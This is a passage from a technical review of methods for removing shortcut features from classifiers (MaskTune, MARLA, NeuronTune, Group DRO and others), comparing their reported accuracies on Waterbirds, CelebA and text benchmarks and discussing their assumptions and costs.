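No selection score computed from images and class labels can fully solve this problem. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone do not determine which features will stay reliable elsewhere. They define the stable features as the direct causes of the label, because their relation to the label stays the same when other things change.

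Their example has two features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a digit, and a label with two values. The data come in equal parts from two environments, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. Two explanations are possible:

| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Colour matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

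In the merged data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, whichever explanation is true. The combinations are equally common too:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% |
| Shape does not | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% |

The two explanations therefore produce the same distribution of training data, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. Suppose the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time in a new environment. A network that uses that feature gets 10% right there, whether the feature is colour or shape. When shape and colour indicate different labels, the network's answer can match only one of them, so no network does well both when shape is stable and when colour is.

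If the environments are known, the stable feature can be identified, because it is the one whose reliability does not change between them. Lin and colleagues confirmed this on two versions of ColoredMNIST by comparing IRM, the approach behind IRMv1, which had the environment labels, with EIIL, which had to infer the environments using a biased first network. The table gives their test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
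|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM on the usual form of the benchmark, where shape is the stable feature. A researcher who tested only that version could conclude that environment labels are unnecessary. When colour was stable instead, EIIL still relied on shape and did far worse than ERM, so its earlier success came from a bias toward shape that happened to suit the benchmark.

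Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. For any dataset of the kind they study, another process could have produced the same distribution with different stable features, including some that were originally shortcuts. The theorem includes implausible processes, some of which people could rule out from what they know about cows. Masking could still work on real photographs, but its success would depend on something besides the images and labels. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. Their own method divides the data into environments using additional information that is often easy to collect, such as the time or place of each example.

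### The assumptions that replace labels

Masking methods use assumptions where other methods use group labels. MaskTune needs three of them to hold if it is to move a network from a shortcut to the core feature:

1. The network learns the shortcut first. Lin and colleagues note that JTT, LfF and EIIL also need a first network that relies heavily on the shortcut. If the core feature comes first, masking it may strengthen a shortcut, even if the network also keeps the core feature.

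2. The mask can isolate the shortcut. This should fail when colour fills the digit, and on a ten-class set of coloured digits Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 13.9% for MaskTune and 47.0% for ERM. They blame masks that removed relevant features. On a two-class version, however, MaskTune scored 72.8% and ERM 56.0%, so overlap does not always defeat it.

3. What remains still predicts the label, and does so through the core feature. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species with no known shortcut, MaskTune lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 70.1%. Species can differ in small markings, and a mask over those may leave too little to tell them apart.

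## How the results compare with methods that use group labels

MaskTune's published scores come close to those of some methods that use group labels, but the strongest methods with group labels are more than 11 points ahead on CelebA. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune with ResNet-50 networks on CelebA hair colour and on a corrected version of Waterbirds. In the table, "validation" means a method uses group labels only to choose its settings.

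| Data | Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spectral decoupling | Validation | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| | Contrastive Input Morphing | Validation | 81.3% | 89.2% |
| | MaskTune | None | 78.0% | 91.3% |
| | DivDis | None | 55.0% | 90.8% |
| | ERM | None | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Corrected Waterbirds | Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.3% | 94.4% |
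| | MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| | ERM | None | 80.8% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, MaskTune is 5.2 points behind spectral decoupling and 23 points ahead of DivDis, the best of the listed alternatives without group labels. JTT and LfF reach about 80% with validation labels but fall below ERM without them. The list of alternatives omits BPA, a method from the same year that infers groups by clustering a network's features. Zheng and colleagues report that BPA reaches 82.5% on CelebA without group labels.

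The size of the CelebA gain is uncertain because the ERM row comes from earlier work, not from the network MaskTune started with. MaskTune's worst-group accuracy is 30.8 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy is 4.3 points lower. Blond men make up less than 1% of the images. If they are the worst group in both rows, MaskTune's accuracy on everyone else is about 4.6 points lower.

### The corrected Waterbirds data

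Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found two faults in Waterbirds. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed these pictures by hand. Some land species also had the label "waterbird", which they attribute to similar species names. They corrected these labels.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) names the three species mislabelled as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. The test set has 5,794 pictures of 200 species, or about 29 per species. These three species would account for about 87 of the 1,284 test pictures labelled "waterbird", or 7%. A network that recognised every bird correctly would score about 93% on waterbirds in the original data. A network can exceed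 that by also learning the wrong labels, which may be how a large ConvNeXt reached 97.2%.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that correcting Waterbirds raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80.8%. But they took the 60% from Sagawa and colleagues, so some of the difference may come from how the two teams trained their networks. Idrissi and colleagues had already reached 85.5% with ERM on the original data. MaskTune's 86.4%, measured on the corrected data, is therefore not comparable with scores on the original Waterbirds.

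The Group DRO result in the table may also be low. When Jo and colleagues corrected the three species' labels and trained Group DRO, it reached 94.1%. They do not mention removing any pictures, so their data may not be identical. MaskTune is 2.9 points behind the Group DRO result in the table, a gap within the variation between runs, but 7.7 points behind Jo and colleagues' result.

### Independent runs of MaskTune

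Lee and colleagues ran MaskTune as a baseline for their method, in which people answer yes-or-no questions about heat maps. Their Waterbirds training set has the same group sizes as the original, so it does not include the corrections.

They also used a biased version of CelebA where the task is instead to tell whether the person is smiling. The shortcut is hair colour. The training set has 10,000 smiling people with black hair, 10,000 unsmiling people with blond hair, and only 100 people for each of the other two combinations.

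In the table, "more ERM" means further ordinary training of the starting network. The group mean weights all four groups equally, unlike average accuracy. For the Background Challenge, the gap is the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds.

| Test | Starting network | More ERM | MaskTune | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 28.4% | 22.5% | 45.7% | 72.3% |
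| Waterbirds, group mean | 72.1% | 70.2% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Biased CelebA, worst group | 32.6% | 37.8% | 37.7% | 83.3% |
| Biased CelebA, group mean | 73.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Background Challenge, random backgrounds | 78.3% | 77.9% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Background Challenge, gap (points) | 13.0 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Most of the gap between MaskTune's 45.7% on Waterbirds in this test and the published 86.4% was there before masking. The starting network scored 28.4%, compared with 80.8% in the original paper. MaskTune removed 24% of the starting network's worst-group errors in this test and 29% in the original one, so its relative effect was similar.

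It is less clear why the starting network was so poor. Lee and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, which may have damaged features the network had learned from ImageNet. The uncorrected labels probably explain only a small part of the difference.

The result on biased CelebA is worse for MaskTune. Its worst-group accuracy was no higher than after more ordinary training, although the group mean did improve. This was despite a smile and hair colour occupying different parts of the picture, which should suit a mask better than the usual hair-colour task. MaskTune may have struggled because hair often covers more than a single mask can hide. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Lee and colleagues searched for good settings for every method.

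Lee and colleagues report accuracy before and after masking on the Background Challenge, which the original paper does not. In their experiment, MaskTune reached 78.1% on random backgrounds, close to the published 78.6%, and the gap was 12.5 points in both papers. But their starting network already scored 78.3%, so masking added nothing on random backgrounds. This suggests that much of the published 3.0-point gain came from comparing MaskTune with a different network. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that MaskTune needs more data, since the original experiment used four times as many training images.

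In the other independent test on Waterbirds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that MaskTune scored lower than ERM when they chose the settings by average accuracy. Similarly, RSC's advantage over ERM disappeared when Schmidt tuned both methods the same way.

### Current methods on the original data

Newer methods without group labels do better than MaskTune on CelebA, and several of them leave the lower layers of the network unchanged. One is MARLA, from Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. It starts from an ERM network and runs it on a fifth of the training data, which they held out from the first stage. If the network gives example $i$'s true label a probability of $p_i$, the example's weight is

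$$\mu_i = \frac{e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma(1-p_j)}}$$

With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose true label gets 10% counts 30 times as much as one whose true label gets 95%. MARLA then finds the $k$ directions in which the last hidden layer's activations $h(x)$ vary most across these weighted examples. With those directions as the columns of $V_k$, it adds a correction to the network's class scores $s(x)$:

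$$s'(x) = s(x) + A^\top V_k^\top h(x)$$

Only $A$ is trained. For two classes and $k = 10$, it contains 20 numbers, compared with 4,096 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50.

The next table compares MARLA with other methods on the original Waterbirds and CelebA. All of the methods use a ResNet-50. Each pair of numbers is worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. PDE trains first on a small balanced set and then gradually adds the rest of the data. GIC infers the groups by comparing the training data with a second dataset, and DPE combines several different final classifiers. Hierarchical DRO is the method of Jo and colleagues.

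| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% / 92.7% | 89.3% / 92.6% |
| PDE | Training and validation | 90.3% / 92.4% | 91.0% / 92.0% |
| Hierarchical DRO | Training and validation | 90.8% / 92.6% | 90.4% / 92.7% |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3% / 89.6% | 89.4% / 91.9% |
| MARLA | Validation | 90.7% / 93.3% | 85.0% / 95.2% |
| MARLA | None | 90.1% / 93.7% | 82.8% / 95.2% |
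| DPE | None | 91.0% / 92.5% | 81.9% / 89.8% |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.2% / 94.4% | 83.1% / 92.0% |
| MaskTune | None | Corrected data only | 78.0% / 91.3% |

On Waterbirds, the best methods without group labels match those that use them, partly because the balanced validation set helps when choosing settings. On CelebA, the best methods without group labels are 6 to 8 points behind those with full group labels.

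The value of group labels on CelebA is clearest when the same method is tested with and without them. GERNE, from Asaad and colleagues, reached 92.0% with group labels for training and validation, 86.3% with validation labels only, and 74.2% with neither. The 92.0% may be optimistic, because they report using worst-group accuracy on the test set to select that model.

MaskTune trails MARLA by 4.8 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but its ERM baseline was also lower, at 47.2% against 57.6%. MaskTune removed 58% of its baseline's worst-group errors, and MARLA removed 59%. A fair ranking would need both methods to start from the same network. Gourabathina and colleagues compare MARLA with 24 baselines, but not with MaskTune, RSC, SIFER or NeuronTune.

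MARLA and NeuronTune reach these scores without changing the lower layers, which supports the view that networks pretrained on ImageNet already contain the core features for these two tasks. The tasks are therefore unlikely to show the advantage of a method that forces a network to learn new features.

NeuronTune's results show that suppressing features can help without creating new ones. When Zheng and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced classes without suppressing any neurons, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA. Suppression raised these to 92.2% and 83.1%.

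The suppression also had to be complete. In a version that refits the last layer on half of the validation set, removing the selected neurons' activations gave 87.3% on CelebA. Reducing them to a fifth of their size gave 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% without suppression. The last layer can probably compensate for a weaker signal by increasing its weights, which it cannot do when the signal is zero.

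SIFER does change the lower layers, but its photograph tests used a ResNet-18, so its results should be compared separately. On ImageNet-A it reached 40.0%, and NeuronTune reached 37.3% with the same type of network. Zheng and colleagues report the best ImageNet-A result among the methods they list, but they do not list SIFER.

### Where group labels fall short

Group labels help only with the groups that someone has identified. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that if Group DRO is given an incomplete list of groups, there is always some group for which, if it is left out, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or Group DRO can choose a model that does worse than ERM on the missing group. The theorem does not mean that every omission does harm.

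They also tested this with real data. On CivilComments, they used labels for comments that mention one identity, such as Muslim, then measured accuracy on groups for all the identities. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they used labels for either race or gender, then tested every combination of the two. MARLA, which used these labels only to choose settings, scored higher than Group DRO in four of the five tests. The differences were 1.9 to 3.9 points, often within the variation between runs.

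Methods that have labels for every group may still do poorly if the examples within a group change between training and testing. Jo and colleagues trained networks on a version of CelebA in which no blond men wore glasses, then tested them on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on ordinary CelebA to 59.8%, and PDE's fell from 91.0% to 56.3%.

Their own method prepares for such changes by altering the activations of the last hidden layer during training. With $n_g$ training examples in group $g$ and last-layer weights $w$, it minimises

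$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\left[\,\max_{\lVert z' - h(x) \rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(w \cdot z',\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximization moves each example's activations in the direction that raises the loss most. The limit on this movement is larger for small groups, whose few examples may not represent the group well. It is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. This method reached 72.1% on the test with glasses, so it recovered less than half of the drop in accuracy.

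Masking aims to make a network use several features, which might help it perform better when one of them changes. Jo and colleagues did not include a masking method in this test.

### Average accuracy and cost

Average accuracies on Waterbirds can't be compared between papers. Jo and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, where most birds are on matching backgrounds, and list 97.3% for ERM. Gourabathina and colleagues list 84.1%, which looks like a plain average over the test set, where half the birds are on the wrong background.

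On CelebA, the training and test sets have a similar mix of groups, so comparisons are safer. MaskTune's loss of about 4 points is not unusual. NeuronTune lost 3.6 points relative to the same ERM result, and Group DRO lost 2.3 relative to a slightly different one. MARLA is the exception, scoring 95.2% compared with 95.0% for ERM. Its correction can act only along a few directions, which may limit the damage to other predictions.

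MaskTune adds less than 10% to the training time on CelebA. Its first stage lasts 20 epochs. Building the masks then takes one forward pass and a short backward pass for each image, and fine-tuning takes one more epoch. Each further round of masking would add a similar amount of computation. A ResNet-50 heat map has 7 × 7 cells, so each mask takes 49 bits, and the masks for all 162,770 CelebA training images fit in about one megabyte.

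Most of the other methods that update the whole network need more compute than masking. JTT trains a second network from scratch, LfF trains two at once, and GERNE computes gradients on two batches at every step. Group DRO takes about as long as one ERM run, but someone first has to label the groups. NeuronTune and MARLA need little compute because they update only the last layer or a small correction to it.

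Searching for good settings can take far more compute than one extra epoch. Jo and colleagues tried eight values of $\epsilon$ and four of another setting, or 32 combinations before any change to the learning rate. MaskTune avoids this search if its default threshold works, but the independent tests give reason to doubt that one threshold suits every dataset.

Collecting human answers also takes work. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their Waterbirds network in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, but collected answers from 5,893 people across their three datasets. Fewer answers may be enough, since worst-group accuracy was 69.7% with answers for 500 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, only 2.6 points lower than with answers for all of them.

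### When no training example breaks the shortcut

Reweighting methods depend on examples in which the shortcut fails. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so giving the waterbirds on land about 19 times the weight balances the two groups. Reweighting would not help if the set had no waterbirds on land. Group DRO would have no loss to compute for that group, and JTT's first network could classify every training example correctly, leaving its error set empty.

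Asaad and colleagues measured what happens as such examples become rarer. They used handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour, and varied the share of exceptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over all groups.

| Exceptions | ERM | JTT | GERNE without training group labels | GERNE with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| 2% | 65.9% | 74.2% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
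| 1% | 52.1% | 62.9% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| 0.5% | 35.2% | 53.0% | 77.3% | 77.8% |

GERNE lost more than 14 points when the share of exceptions fell from 5% to 0.5%, even with correct group labels. Giving the exceptions more weight does not add new ones, and at 0.5% there were only 249 among 55,000 images. Group labels for training added at most 1.2 points, so the number of exceptions mattered much more than knowing which images they were. GERNE's theory assumes that every group has at least one example, and the method has no way to handle an empty group.

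MARLA and NeuronTune also need errors caused by the shortcut, although these can come from held-out data. Deep feature reweighting can use a separately collected labelled set, and DivDis and D-BAT can use unlabelled images. If none of these sources contains exceptions to the shortcut, masking is one of the few remaining options.

MaskTune's main tests do not show how well it works when a shortcut never fails. In its test with the blue square, 1% of the digits in each class broke the shortcut, and Waterbirds and CelebA also contain exceptions. The best evidence for removing a shortcut that never fails comes from SIFER, which succeeded on coloured digits but learned little from the photographs paired with digits. A simple test would be to run MaskTune on Waterbirds without the 240 mismatched training birds and compare the result with the 82.4% that DivDis scored on data of that kind.

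Masking also helps little when few training images break the shortcut. On biased CelebA, where 1% did, MaskTune's worst-group accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 44.4% for LfF. Lee and colleagues say JTT and LfF help little here because the starting network misclassifies few training images, but this does not explain why MaskTune also gained so little.

### Text, hospital records and language models

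Some of the methods that work on the last layer also apply to text. Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronTune with BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune to classify text. In MultiNLI, a negation such as "never" is a shortcut for deciding that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, the shortcut is a reference to a demographic group, which a classifier may take as a sign that the comment is toxic. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

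| Method | Group labels | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced classes | None | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| NeuronTune | None | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 70.8% | 81.8% |

NeuronTune slightly exceeds deep feature reweighting on both datasets. Suppression matters much more on MultiNLI than on CivilComments, where balancing the classes accounts for 24 of the 25 points gained over ERM.

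Gourabathina and colleagues also used BERT and report 71.6% for MARLA on CivilComments, but this is not directly comparable with NeuronTune's 82.4%. They list deep feature reweighting without group labels at 64.4%, far below the 81.8% in the table, so the two papers may differ in how they define the groups as well as in how they choose settings.

They also tested MARLA on hospital records, where the groups combine patients' age, sex or race. On intensive care records, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. On records of heart patients, it gained 0.9 points over ERM, less than its variation between runs. Without group labels, JTT reached 67.2% on the heart records, compared with 93.3% for ERM, so a method designed to protect small groups can lower accuracy for them.

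The MaskTune, RSC and SIFER papers report tests on image classifiers only, while the NeuronTune paper reports tests on both image and text classifiers. None of the four covers text-generating language models or reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

Masking would need some changes to work on a reward model. Reward models usually give a single score instead of choosing a class, so the heat map would have to show which words affected that score. Some shortcuts also aren't tied to particular words. If a reward model gave long answers higher scores, hiding a few words would leave most of the length intact. But length is easy to measure, so anyone who suspected this shortcut could create group labels automatically and use Group DRO. Masking would be more useful for a shortcut that nobody had thought to measure, as long as it appeared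 in particular words.
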